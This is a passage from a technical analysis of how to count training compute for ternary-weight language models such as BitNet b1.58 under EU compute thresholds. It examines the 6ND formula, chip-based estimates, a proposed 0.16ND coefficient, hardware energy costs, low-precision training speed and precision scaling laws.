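Developers should therefore count zero weights like any others. This also lets them do the calculation before training, when nobody knows how many weights will end up at zero. Leaving out the zeros would have only a modest effect anyway. If the latent weights follow a bell curve, BitNet's rounding rule sets about 31% of them to zero. Excluding those from the forward product and the input gradients would reduce 6*ND* to about 4.8*ND*, a difference just within the Commission's 30% margin.

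### The count for BitNet b1.58 2B4T

The name of this model gives its size and training data, 2 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, describe it as the first open-source model of this size trained from scratch with such weights. The count is:

*C* ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^22

This total is a little under half of the 10^23 operations that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, and about 0.5% of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The inputs are round numbers, but more exact ones would not bring the total to 10^23, since a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 4.2 billion parameters to reach it. Whether European law counts integer operations doesn't matter here, because leaving them out would only lower the total.

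The formula above covers pre-training, the main stage of training. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on instructions and conversations, and afterwards on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). Both stages update the parameters, so they belong in the count. Ma and colleagues give no token totals for these stages, but the model could have processed another 4.3 trillion tokens before reaching 10^23 operations, more than it processed in pre-training.

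Preference training takes slightly more compute per token because a frozen copy of the model also processes the text, so the formula becomes 8*ND*. This stage is still usually a tiny part of the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that it took about 5 × 10^20 operations for Tülu 405B, an open model built on Llama 3.1, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training.

Ternary training raises the count slightly in one way. Ma and colleagues found that their model needed more passes through the instruction data than 16-bit models of similar size. Each extra pass increases *D*, so the usual formula already includes the added operations.

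### The same run counted from its chips

The hardware method ignores the model's design and starts from the machines:

*C* = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Ma and colleagues do not report how many chips they used or for how long, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose a developer trained the same model on 256 Nvidia H100s for 474,000 seconds, or about five and a half days. At the H100's BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 40% utilisation:

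256 × 474,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 4.8 × 10^22

Choosing the peak speed is difficult because chip makers publish one for each number format, and GPU specifications have no entry for ternary weights. According to Ma and colleagues, GPUs and their software libraries are built mainly for formats such as BF16, INT8 and INT4, and generally have no native support for multiplying ternary weights by 8-bit activations.

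A developer looking for the nearest entry might choose the 8-bit peak, since BitNet's activations have 8 bits. That speed is twice as high, which doubles the estimate for the same run to 9.6 × 10^22 operations. The error is half of the reported figure, well beyond the 30% margin. A regulator who applied that margin to the reported figure could no longer tell whether the model was above or below 10^23.

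The developer should use the chip's peak for the arithmetic it performs. That is the BF16 peak if the chip multiplies the rounded weights as BF16 numbers, as it does with the published method on most modern hardware. The utilisation figure has to refer to the same peak. If the developer used the 8-bit peak for both, the peak would double and utilisation would fall from 40% to 20%, so the operation count would stay the same.

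Erben and colleagues advise developers to use the precision of each phase when a training run switches between number formats. They also recommend using the smallest format's peak throughput as a cautious assumption when several jobs share a chip and can't be separated, for example 16-bit training and 8-bit text generation. It would be a mistake to apply the second recommendation to BitNet, because its low-precision and high-precision numbers belong to the same job, and the low-precision ones don't speed up the published training code.

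The problem would be harder if a developer did run the forward product in 8-bit integers. Suppose this part ran twice as fast and the gradients stayed in BF16. The forward third of the operations would take half as long, and the whole run would take five sixths as long. The correct average peak would then be 1.2 times the BF16 peak. Using the BF16 peak would give 5*ND*, which is still within the Commission's margin around 6*ND*, but using the 8-bit peak would give 10*ND*. If the input gradients also ran at 8-bit speed, even the BF16 peak would give only 4*ND*, which is outside the margin.

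Comparing the two methods is a useful check, but it may not reveal a factor-of-two error. Erben and colleagues compared estimates from hardware and from model design for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They cite earlier work in which the gap sometimes reached a factor of two when some inputs were guesses. A regulator who saw estimates of 4.8 × 10^22 and 9.6 × 10^22 might easily regard the gap as normal.

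Erben and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is closer to the smaller one. Here that is 6.4 × 10^22. The true figure is within 30% of that, so averaging would bring the reported figure within the margin without correcting the mistake.

They prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works with any training technique and doesn't require developers to disclose their designs. For ternary models, the 6*ND* formula is preferable because it needs only the number of parameters and tokens, whereas the hardware method requires reliable records of which arithmetic the chips performed and for how long.

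### The proposal to count 0.16ND

Erben and colleagues give conflicting advice on ternary models. In their annex, they recommend counting every operation equally, regardless of precision, because models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally in capability. But in their discussion of quantisation, they suggest that BitNet could reduce the coefficient in 6*ND* to as little as 0.16 for large models, and they recommend counting the "actual operations performed" instead of their full-precision equivalents.

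A footnote explains where 0.16 comes from. It takes the energy used by the multiplications and additions of a 16-bit model with 30 billion parameters and compares it with the figure for a BitNet of the same size:

16-bit model: 5.21 + 2.45 = 7.66

BitNet: 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20

7.66 ÷ 0.20 = 38.3, and 6 ÷ 38.3 ≈ 0.16

Erben and colleagues give these energies in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and describe them as the energy that operations consume. The numbers come from the original paper on the 1-bit version, *BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023). *BitNet* reports them in joules, and each is the total for an input of 512 tokens. A quick calculation confirms that joules are correct. A model with 30 billion parameters performs about 1.5 × 10^13 multiplications on 512 tokens. At the paper's figure of 0.34 picojoules per 16-bit multiplication, that comes to about 5.2 joules.

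Because the same mistake affects both energies, their ratio is still 38.3. The correct unit makes it clear that this ratio describes the energy a finished model needs to process some text. Wang and colleagues chose to measure this inference energy because it grows with use, while training happens only once. They did not estimate training energy.

The footnote therefore substitutes energy use for the number of operations, although an addition that uses a thirty-eighth of the energy is still one addition. It also applies a saving from the forward pass to all six operations in the training formula, four of which belong to the backward pass.

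Erben and colleagues describe the result as a formula for BitNet's inference compute, but it is wrong for inference too. Inference takes 2*ND*, so the same energy ratio would give about 0.05*ND*. The footnote also gives the alternative of dividing the number of parameters by 38, which would treat a 30-billion-parameter model as one with about 0.8 billion. But training would still have to calculate gradients for all 30 billion latent weights.

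Even without these errors, an energy ratio would be a poor basis for a legal count, because it depends on what is being compared. The same calculation gives quite different coefficients with other figures from the BitNet papers. The 71.4 in the last row is Ma and colleagues' 2024 estimate for matrix multiplication in BitNet b1.58. The sizes in nanometres refer to generations of chip manufacturing.

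| Comparison | Energy ratio | 6 ÷ ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, against 16-bit, 7 nm chips | 38.3 | 0.16 |
| 30 billion parameters, against 16-bit, 45 nm chips | 31.5 | 0.19 |
| 30 billion parameters, against 32-bit, 7 nm chips | 130 | 0.05 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, against 16-bit, 7 nm chips | 28 | 0.21 |
| BitNet b1.58 matrix products only, against 16-bit, 7 nm chips | 71.4 | 0.08 |

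Under such a rule, a developer's official training compute would depend on which older model and which chip the regulator chose for comparison.

The advice to count the operations actually performed is more reasonable than the number given with it. With the published training code, the chip performs every multiplication, so the count is 6*ND*, the same as under equal counting. On a chip that handled ternary weights natively, the forward product and the input gradients would need additions but almost no multiplications, so each would fall from 2*ND* to *ND*. The weight gradients would stay at 2*ND*, for a total of 4*ND*.

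Even a count weighted by energy would be much higher than 0.16*ND* if it covered all of training. The forward product would fall to 0.05*ND*. The input gradients would count as 0.64*ND*, because the chip would only add 16-bit numbers, which by the BitNet papers' estimates takes about 32% of the energy of multiplying and adding them. The table applies each method to a run that the usual formula counts as 10^26 operations.

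| Method | Forward | Input gradients | Weight gradients | Total | A run of 10^26 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6*ND* | 10^26 |
| Ternary chip, leaving out avoided multiplications | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4*ND* | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| Ternary chip, weighted by arithmetic energy | 0.05 | 0.64 | 2 | 2.7*ND* | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues' footnote | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.16*ND* | 2.6 × 10^24 |

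Only the last method would bring the total for a model trained with 10^26 operations, the American threshold, below the European threshold of 10^25. A developer using it could perform about 3.8 × 10^26 operations before reaching the European threshold and 3.8 × 10^27 before reaching the American one. A ternary model trained with 10^27 operations, roughly the scale of today's leading models, would have an official total of 2.6 × 10^25 and fall outside all three state laws.

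Erben and colleagues list the link to cost among the advantages of measuring compute, and a threshold could reasonably be based on cost. But a cost-based rule would need figures for the energy or price of complete training runs, and 0.16*ND* includes neither. The study is also only advisory. The Joint Research Centre published it with a note that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and the Commission's guidelines require operations to be counted equally, with no exception for BitNet.

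## What a low-bit operation costs in hardware

The energy ratio behind 0.16*ND* covers only one of the costs of an operation. There are at least five:

- Arithmetic energy is what a chip's adders and multipliers use.
- Chip area is the silicon those circuits occupy, which limits how many fit on one chip.
- Throughput is the number of operations, or tokens of text, that a chip gets through per second.
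- Total energy also includes moving numbers between memory and the arithmetic circuits, and between chips.
- Money is what the developer pays, usually for hours of chip time.

Low precision can reduce all five, but by very different factors. The best-known figures for ternary models are for arithmetic energy, where the saving is largest.

### Energy per addition and multiplication

Both BitNet papers start from estimates of the energy a single operation uses. Wang and colleagues took theirs from a 2014 conference paper by the engineer Mark Horowitz and from a later work. The values are in picojoules.

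| Format | Addition, 45 nm | Multiplication, 45 nm | Addition, 7 nm | Multiplication, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.38 | 1.31 |
| FP16 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| INT8 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

Multiplication takes more energy than addition because the circuit has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Floating-point addition also uses a lot of energy, since the circuit must line up the two exponents before adding. At 7 nm, an FP16 addition uses 23 times as much energy as an INT8 addition, although the numbers are only twice as long.

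An ordinary 16-bit layer performs one multiplication and one addition per weight and token. A ternary layer performs one 8-bit integer addition:

(0.34 + 0.16) ÷ 0.007 ≈ 71.4

Ma and colleagues report a 71.4-fold saving in arithmetic energy for matrix products on 7 nm chips, but ternary weights account for only part of it. A model with 8-bit weights and activations would use 0.077 picojoules per weight, already 6.5 times less than the 16-bit model. Ternary weights remove the multiplication, which saves another factor of 11. A developer who would otherwise use 8-bit integers would therefore cut arithmetic energy by a factor of 11 at most.

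The other well-known figure, a 38.8-fold saving (38.3 from the rounded totals in the last section), is for a complete BitNet with 30 billion parameters. The saving is lower mainly because attention uses no weights, so ternary weights save nothing there. The calculation below assumes 48 layers, a width of 7,168 and an input of 512 tokens, with attention left at 16 bits.

| Part of the model | Multiply-accumulates | 16-bit model | BitNet |
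|---|---|---|---|
| Products with weights | 15.15 trillion | 7.58 J | 0.106 J |
| Attention | 0.18 trillion | 0.09 J | 0.090 J |
| Scaling | n/a | none | 0.001 J |
| Total | 15.33 trillion | 7.67 J | 0.197 J |

The ratio is about 39, so attention accounts for nearly all of the difference between 71.4 and 38.8. Attention makes up just over 1% of the multiply-accumulates but uses almost half of BitNet's arithmetic energy.

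Both savings are calculated estimates for running a trained model. They exclude the energy needed to fetch numbers from memory. They also calculate the energy for each addition as if the running total had 8 bits, although a sum of 4,096 8-bit activations can need 20 bits. The 16-bit estimate has a similar flaw, because GPUs usually add 16-bit products in FP32.

### Chip area and lookup tables

A chip built for ternary weights wouldn't need full multipliers. *Hardware Generation and Exploration of Lookup Table-Based Accelerators* (Geens, Heldens and colleagues, 2026) measures how much silicon this would save, using circuit designs generated for a 16 nm process. Each design handles a block of 32 × 32 weights with FP16 activations.

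| Design | How it applies a ternary weight | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Full multiplier | Expands the weight to FP16 and multiplies | 0.268 mm² |
| Sign flip | Keeps, negates or drops the activation, then adds | 0.197 mm² |
| Lookup table | Picks a ready-made sum of three activations, then adds | 0.120 mm² |

Replacing the multipliers with sign flips saves only about a quarter of the area, because the large FP16 adders remain. The lookup table reduces the number of adders. Three ternary weights can combine the activations 3, 8 and 2 from the earlier example in 27 ways, such as 3 + 8 + 2 = 13 or 3 − 8 = −5. Every result except zero has an opposite, so the circuit needs to store only 13 sums. It calculates them once and reuses them for all the block's outputs, which depend on the same activations.

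With FP16 activations, the best design is 2.23 times smaller than the full multiplier. BitNet uses 8-bit activations, however, and Geens and colleagues found that a lookup table brings almost no further benefit with INT8 activations, because 8-bit adders are already about as small as the circuits that read the table.

Slim-Llama, a manufactured chip, runs binary and ternary models at 189.8 trillion operations per second per watt, or about 0.005 picojoules per operation. The BitNet papers assume 0.007 picojoules for an 8-bit addition, so real chips can achieve roughly the modelled savings. But Slim-Llama is a 4.69-milliwatt processor that runs models and doesn't train them.

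### Why 4-bit training is not four times as fast

FP4 is the narrowest format that Nvidia's current training chips support directly, so it gives the best evidence of how much a theoretical gain shrinks in a real training run. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists peak FP4 speed as four times the BF16 peak on GB200 chips and six times on the GB300. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) confirms the factor of four for matrix multiplication alone on the closely related B200, with 1,926 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 7,700 trillion in FP4.

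Complete training runs gain much less. Nvidia compared formats on B200s using models with 8 billion parameters and reached 1,165 trillion FLOP/s per chip in BF16 and 1,850 trillion in NVFP4, which is 1.59 times as fast. Utilisation, measured against the microbenchmarks, fell from 60% in BF16 to 24% in NVFP4. PyTorch's *Accelerating 2K scale pre-training up to 1.28x with TorchAO, MXFP8 and TorchTitan* reports tests of an 8-bit format on a much larger cluster. Hu's *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports tests of both Nvidia's software and his own on GB200s. *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest 4-bit gain, from training a model on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4.

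| Training run | Format | Speed compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 70 billion parameters, 1,856 chips | MXFP8 | 1.22 to 1.28 |
| Nvidia, 8 billion parameters | MXFP8 | 1.32 |
| Nvidia, 8 billion parameters | NVFP4 | 1.59 |
| Hu, 8 billion parameters, Nvidia's software | NVFP4 | 1.47 |
| Hu, 8 billion parameters, his own software | MXFP4 | 2.01 |
| Fishman and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | NVFP4 | about 1.2 |

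The gain of 1.59 is about what we would expect if FP4 made half of the work four times as fast and left the rest unchanged. If the matrix products that moved to FP4 had taken half of the BF16 run, the new run would be 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as fast.

Nvidia keeps the last four layers in BF16, a higher-precision format, because its models failed to train with every layer in NVFP4. Doing so reduces speed only slightly. When Hu kept the last four of 32 layers in BF16, throughput fell by only 2%. Fishman and colleagues kept none of their model's layers in BF16 during this stage, and still gained only 20% in speed.

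Preparing the numbers takes more of the time. Before each matrix product, the chip has to find the largest value in every block, work out a scaling factor, round the values and pack them together. NVFP4 also has a scaling factor for the whole matrix, so the chip has to search the whole matrix before it can pack any of it. The backward pass reads the same matrices in the other direction, which requires a second packed copy. If separate programs do these jobs, the chip repeatedly writes 16-bit intermediate results to memory and reads them back.

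Hu's software combines these steps. His fastest version uses MXFP4, which has no matrix-wide factor. It ran twice as fast as BF16, partly because he also used larger batches on each chip, but the model's final training loss was 6.5% higher than with BF16. A more careful version ran at 1.98 times the BF16 speed and reduced that gap to 2.1%.

Attention is another obstacle. Nvidia's recipe keeps attention, the output layer, the normalisation steps and the optimiser at higher precision. Hu (2026) found in a companion report, *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, that faster matrix products make the remaining steps of attention the bottleneck. Hu's partly 4-bit, partly 8-bit attention made a complete training update at most 1.14 times as fast, and every run that used 4 bits for more of the attention computation failed to train.

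Chips in large clusters also have to exchange gradients and partial results. Nvidia's recipe keeps these in FP32 and BF16, so this traffic doesn't shrink when the multiplications are done in four bits. All of these overheads would affect ternary hardware too. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* concludes that memory bandwidth and the overhead of starting each program already limit these chips more than their arithmetic circuits do.

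### Ternary weights on ordinary processors

The arithmetic circuits in current GPUs and CPUs accept a fixed set of formats that doesn't include ternary weights. The software therefore expands each weight to a supported format, such as FP16, and the chip then performs a full multiplication.

Ternary models still run faster on GPUs, because their weights take up less memory. When a model generates text for one user, the chip reads every weight for each new token and does very little arithmetic with each one, so reading takes most of the time. With weights stored in 2 bits, Ma and colleagues measured a speed-up of 2.71 times at 3 billion parameters and 4.1 times at 70 billion. In training, the chip uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once, so faster reading helps much less.

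Results on CPUs also suggest that storage matters more than avoiding multiplication. *Bitnet.cpp* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents several routines for ternary models. One looks up sums of three activations, much like the circuit described above. Another stores each weight in 2 bits and multiplies in the usual way. The multiplying routine produced the largest speedup over 16-bit software, 6.25 times. The lookup routine was up to 1.65 times as fast as a multiplying routine that stored weights at almost the same density, a comparison that better measures the effect of the lookups.

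Packing three ternary weights into 5 bits takes less space than giving each weight 2 bits, but *Sherry* (2026) explains that it often makes a model slower, because processors handle data best in regular units.

By contrast, Dade, Morri and colleagues (2026), in *Litespark Inference For CPUs*, store each ternary weight in 8 bits, as the CPU's dot-product instructions require. Those instructions multiply 8-bit numbers and add the results, although the paper describes its method as free of multiplication. The reported speed-ups, 18-fold on Apple chips and up to 96-fold on Intel and AMD processors, look so large mainly because the comparison is with standard PyTorch, which treats ternary weights as ordinary floating-point numbers. The paper also says that a 2-billion-parameter model takes up 556 MB in this form, although 2 billion 8-bit weights need 2 GB.

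### Total energy and money

Microsoft reports that running a ternary model with its software uses 55% to 82% less energy on CPUs than running a 16-bit model, a reduction by a factor of 2.2 to 5.6 depending on the hardware. This is far below the modelled factor of 71.4 because a real processor also uses energy for memory and everything else it does while the model runs. Microsoft's figures are for running models, and there seem to be no comparable measurements for training them.

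The dollar cost of training depends mostly on throughput, because developers rent chips by the hour or buy them and use them for a few years. If NVFP4 made Heim and Koessler's $70 million run of 10^26 operations 1.59 times as fast on the same chips, the cost would fall to about $44 million.

A ternary run would not get that discount today. Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning LLMs to 1.58bit* explains that its developers train in full precision and round the weights along the way, so the rounding is extra work. Special software doesn't necessarily remove that extra work. OpenBMB's *BitCPM CANN 3B* belongs to a family of models trained with custom ternary operations on Huawei's Ascend chips, and a news-feed summary of the project, *BitCPM-CANN*, puts the training overhead at 4.5%. With that overhead, the $70 million run would cost about $73 million. A developer training a ternary model on today's hardware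 therefore probably pays slightly more for each counted operation than one using BF16.

### The most that ternary training could save

Future chips could change this, but the structure of a training step limits how much. The forward product, the input gradients and the weight gradients each take 2*ND* operations, and only the first two use the weights. If a chip could compute the forward product using no time or energy, 4*ND* operations would remain, so the time and energy for the step would fall by at most a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. If the input gradients also took no time or energy, only 2*ND* operations would remain, and the reduction would be at most a factor of 3.

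A real chip would fall short of both limits, because additions also use resources. For example, the energy-weighted count of 2.7*ND* in the last section corresponds to a 2.2-fold saving. The limits also apply only to matrix products. If these take only half the time of a training step, as Nvidia's NVFP4 results suggest, the possible gain in speed is much smaller.

| Products that cost nothing | Limit for the matrix products | Limit for a step that is half matrix products |
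|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Forward and input gradients | 3 times | 1.5 times |

A factor of 3 still matters near a threshold. The $70 million run would cost about $23 million, so a firm could run three times as many operations on the same budget. But 3 is much less than the factor of 38 assumed in the 0.16*ND* proposal.

### Low-bit gradients

The limit of 3 assumes that the weight gradients still take 16-bit arithmetic. Developers can already avoid this with NVFP4 training, in which the chip performs all three products on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia has used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens.

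Gradients are difficult to round because many of them are tiny, and small errors in the same direction add up over millions of steps. Nvidia's recipe addresses this with stochastic rounding. FP4 can hold 1 and 1.5 but nothing in between, so the software rounds 1.1 down to 1 80% of the time and up to 1.5 20% of the time. This makes individual results less accurate, but their average is 1.1.

The recipe also spreads out unusually large values before rounding them. In the simplest case, it replaces two numbers with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which turns 10 and 0 into 7.07 and 7.07. Applying the same transformation to both inputs leaves their dot product unchanged. Nvidia applies it in blocks of 16 and only for the weight gradients.

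Such methods are still improving. *Quartet II* (2026) reports final prediction errors 1.26% and 1.44% above BF16 in two tests, compared with 1.56% and 1.92% for Nvidia's recipe. It also found that most of the slower rounding steps occur in the backward pass, so the forward pass gets closer to the full speed of FP4. This makes it harder to speed up training, since the backward pass, which computes the gradients, contains two thirds of the operations.

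Combining ternary weights with 4-bit gradients would raise the theoretical limit considerably. If the forward product and input gradients took no time and the weight gradients ran four times as fast, the matrix products would run 12 times as fast as in BF16. But a conventional model could also be trained entirely in FP4, and compared with that, ternary weights could again speed up the matrix products by at most a factor of 3. It is also uncertain whether a model with ternary weights would still learn well from such coarse gradients.

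### Training without latent weights

Other researchers have tried to remove the latent weights. *ECO* (2026) stores only the rounded weights and adds each step's rounding error to the momentum, a running average of past gradients that the optimiser uses for its next update. Its appendix proves that an ideal version, which also stores the previous rounding error, would produce exactly the same rounded weights as training with a full-precision copy.

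Bonin (2026), in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, reduces training memory further for binary models. Conventional training of a binary model keeps 97 bits per weight: one for the weight itself, 32 for its latent copy and 64 for Adam's two running averages. Bonin replaces the latent copy and the averages with a counter of 2 to 8 bits. Each update moves the counter, and when it reaches a threshold, the weight flips from +1 to −1 or back.

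Stochastic rounding lets a 4-bit counter register updates much smaller than the gap between its levels. The counter has 16 levels between −1 and 1, about 0.13 apart, whereas a typical update is about 0.001. Ordinary rounding would return the counter to the same level every time, so the weight would never change. Stochastic rounding moves the counter to the next level about once in 130 such updates.

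With 8-bit counters and a limit on the size of each update, the loss stayed between 2.3% below and 2.9% above that of conventional binary training. The largest binary part of any of these models had 19 million parameters, and 4-bit counters did noticeably worse at that size. These results are not enough to conclude that the method works for models thousands of times larger.

Removing latent weights saves memory, but it doesn't by itself remove any of the three matrix products, since updating each counter still requires a gradient. Bonin's scaling tests also used binary activations, which matters more for the limit of 3 because the weight gradients then combined ordinary gradients with values of −1 and +1. A suitable chip could calculate those weight gradients by addition and subtraction, leaving almost no multiplications in the binary layers at any stage of training.

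### How long new formats take to spread

Even a successful method takes years to become normal practice. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers 837 notable models and identifies the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 were each used in about half of new models by around their third year and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI expected FP8 to become standard by around 2028, possibly followed later by 4-bit training. The sample has few recent models from the leading laboratories, which rarely publish such details and tend to adopt new formats early.

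Those formats depended on chips that supported them. FP4 now has such chips, and developers have begun to use them for long training runs. Fishman and colleagues, for example, trained on trillions of tokens in NVFP4. No widely available chip yet multiplies by ternary weights directly. If one went on sale in 2027 and ternary training spread as quickly as BF16 did, about half of new models would use it by 2030. It would probably spread more slowly, because BF16 only changed how developers stored numbers, while ternary training also restricts the values a model's weights can take.

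## How much capability an operation buys at low precision

Equal counting assumes that models trained with the same number of operations are about equally capable, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum asserts this but gives no measurements. The direct test is to train models that differ only in precision and compare their loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e^loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

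### Effective parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. Most had 30 to 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and the team checked some predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion. They found that a model with rounded weights performs like a smaller model with unrounded ones. The size of that smaller model is the number of effective parameters:

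*N*_eff = *N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/*γ*))

Here *N* is the actual number of parameters, *P* is the number of bits per weight during training, and *γ* is a fitted constant, about 2.67, for how sensitive the model is to rounding. *N*_eff then takes the place of *N* in the usual scaling law, where *D* is the number of training tokens and the other symbols are fitted constants:

loss = *a*/*N*_eff^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β* + *ε*

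The first term is the error from too small a model, the second is the error from too little data, and *ε* is the error that remains however large the model and dataset are. Rounding the weights affects only the first term.

An appendix adds a detail that matters at very low precision. The actual fit includes an offset of 0.30 in the exponent, which the main text leaves out to keep the formula readable. For a ternary weight, 1.585 ÷ 2.67 is 0.593, and subtracting the offset leaves 0.289. Since e^−0.289 is 0.75, only a quarter of the parameters remain effective. For a model with a billion parameters, the results are:

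| Bits per weight | Effective parameters, main formula | With the offset | Inside the fitted data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 997 million | 997 million | Yes |
| 8 | 950 million | 932 million | Yes |
| 4 | 776 million | 696 million | Yes |
| 1.58 | 447 million | 251 million | No; the lowest fitted precision is 3 bits |

If the last row were right, a ternary model would need about four times as many parameters as a 16-bit model, and therefore four times as many operations, to do equally well on the same text. A ternary run of 10^25 operations would then perform about as well as a 16-bit run of 2.5 × 10^24. Without the offset, the factor is 2.2. In both cases, the operation count would overstate the ternary model's capability by far more than the Commission's 30% margin.

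Kumar and colleagues also compared five models trained on the same 16 billion tokens. They made each model's size inversely proportional to the number of bits in its numbers, so all five would use the same computing resources if the resources per operation were proportional to its bits. The operation counts below come from the usual formula.

| Format | Parameters | Operations | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
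| FP32 | 220 million | 2.1 × 10^19 | 3.198 |
| BF16 | 440 million | 4.2 × 10^19 | 3.057 |
| FP8 | 880 million | 8.4 × 10^19 | 3.009 |
| FP6 | 1.17 billion | 1.1 × 10^20 | 2.997 |
| FP4 | 1.76 billion | 1.7 × 10^20 | 3.233 |

Counting operations equally at every precision works well at 8 bits. The fitted constants imply that a BF16 model with 880 million parameters would reach a loss of about 2.99, barely better than the FP8 model's 3.009. Equal counting fails at 4 bits, because the FP4 model took four times as many operations as the BF16 model and still did worse. But these runs used simple rounding, and applied it to the activations and the attention calculation as well as the weights. The newer 4-bit recipes described in the last section reach a loss within about 2% of BF16's for the same number of operations.

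Kumar and colleagues conclude that 7 to 8 bits is the best training precision, and that developers will probably have to stop at 4 bits or above. Both conclusions assume bit-weighted counting, in which the compute counted for an operation is proportional to its bit width. If every operation counts the same, lowering the precision has no benefit under their formula, because it only reduces the number of effective parameters.

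"Scaling Laws for Precision" uses one architecture throughout, and it notes that low-precision training often comes with design changes that "can close much of the gap" with full-precision models. It also warns that its constants are unlikely to be useful in other settings.

### Exponent bits, fraction bits and more data

*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by researchers at Tencent and several universities, replaces the single bit width with separate terms for exponent and fraction bits. The researchers trained 366 models with 41 to 679 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and tested the resulting formula on models with 1.2, 7 and 70 billion. They call it the Capybara law. It leaves the ordinary scaling law for BF16 unchanged and adds a penalty for low precision:

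extra loss = (*D*^*β* / *N*^*α*) × log2(*B*) / (*c* × (*E* + 0.5)^3.19 × (*M* + 0.5)^2.95)

*E* is the number of exponent bits, *M* is the number of fraction bits, *B* is the number of values that share a scaling factor, and *c* is a constant. Exponent bits help slightly more than fraction bits, but a balance of the two is better than many of either. For example, a 6-bit format with one exponent bit and four fraction bits has 2.6 times the penalty of one with three exponent bits and two fraction bits. Bit width alone therefore doesn't determine how much capability an operation adds, which is a problem for any rule that weights operations by bits.

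The more important change is the *D*^*β* at the front. In the earlier formula, rounding removes a fixed share of the parameters however long the model trains. Under the Capybara law, the penalty grows with the amount of training text. The paper's appendix converts the penalty into effective parameters, and with its constants and blocks of 128 values the shares are:

| Training tokens | FP8 | FP4 |
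|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 99.8% | 88% |
| 100 billion | 99.6% | 75% |
| 1 trillion | 99% | 42% |
| 10 trillion | 96% | 10% |

The last two rows lie beyond the data used to fit the law. Because one part of the loss falls with more text and another part rises, there is also a critical data size, after which further training makes the model worse. For a model with a billion parameters, the paper's estimate is 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4. By the fitted constants, a model ten times larger has a critical data size only 1.7 times as large.

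If this were generally true, equal counting would fail badly for large low-precision models, which need trillions of tokens. But the exact figures are doubtful. For a 12-billion-parameter model with FP4 blocks of 16, the same constants give a critical size of about 1.2 trillion tokens. Nvidia trained its NVFP4 model of that size on 10 trillion, which would mean that nearly nine tenths of the run made the model worse. That is hard to believe. The law describes simple rounding to the nearest value, while Nvidia's recipe uses several techniques to limit the damage from rounding.

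The law is even less accurate when extended to ternary weights. The lowest precision visible in its experiments is 3 bits, and the closest match to a ternary weight is a format with a sign, one fraction bit and no exponent. For that format, the law gives a critical size of about 4 billion tokens for a model with 3 billion parameters. Yet Ma and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter BitNet b1.58 on 100 billion tokens and again on 2 trillion, and the longer run scored about 7 points higher on each of the three benchmarks they report for both. They changed the training data and some of the scoring between the two runs, but a ternary model can clearly keep learning long after the point at which the extended law predicts it will get worse.

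### Ternary models and their 16-bit counterparts

The best evidence on ternary weights comes from pairs of models with the same number of parameters and training tokens, and therefore the same number of operations. Ma and colleagues trained three such pairs on 100 billion tokens. The score in the table is average accuracy over seven benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge. The predicted gap for each model size comes from Kumar and colleagues' constants, with the offset.

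| Parameters | 16-bit perplexity | Ternary perplexity | Measured gap | Predicted gap | 16-bit score | Ternary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 12.33 | 12.87 | +4.4% | +19% | 45.5 | 44.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.25 | 11.29 | +0.4% | +13% | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| 3 billion | 10.04 | 9.91 | −1.3% | +9% | 49.7 | 50.2 |

The measured gaps are much smaller than the predicted ones, which suggests that the effective-parameter formula is too pessimistic when extended down to 1.58 bits. The benchmark scores are less informative. On WinoGrande, one of the seven benchmarks, guessing between the two answers to each question would score 50%, and all six models scored between 53.9% and 59.3%. Scores this close to chance can hide real differences in ability.

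Ma and colleagues compared their 3-billion-parameter ternary model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, with StableLM-3B, an open 16-bit model trained on the same number of tokens. The ternary model averaged 74.3% on five benchmarks and StableLM 73.2%. Parameters and operations are again roughly equal. But the two models come from different developers, and Ma and colleagues took StableLM's scores from its technical report, so small differences in data or testing could account for the 1.1-point gap.

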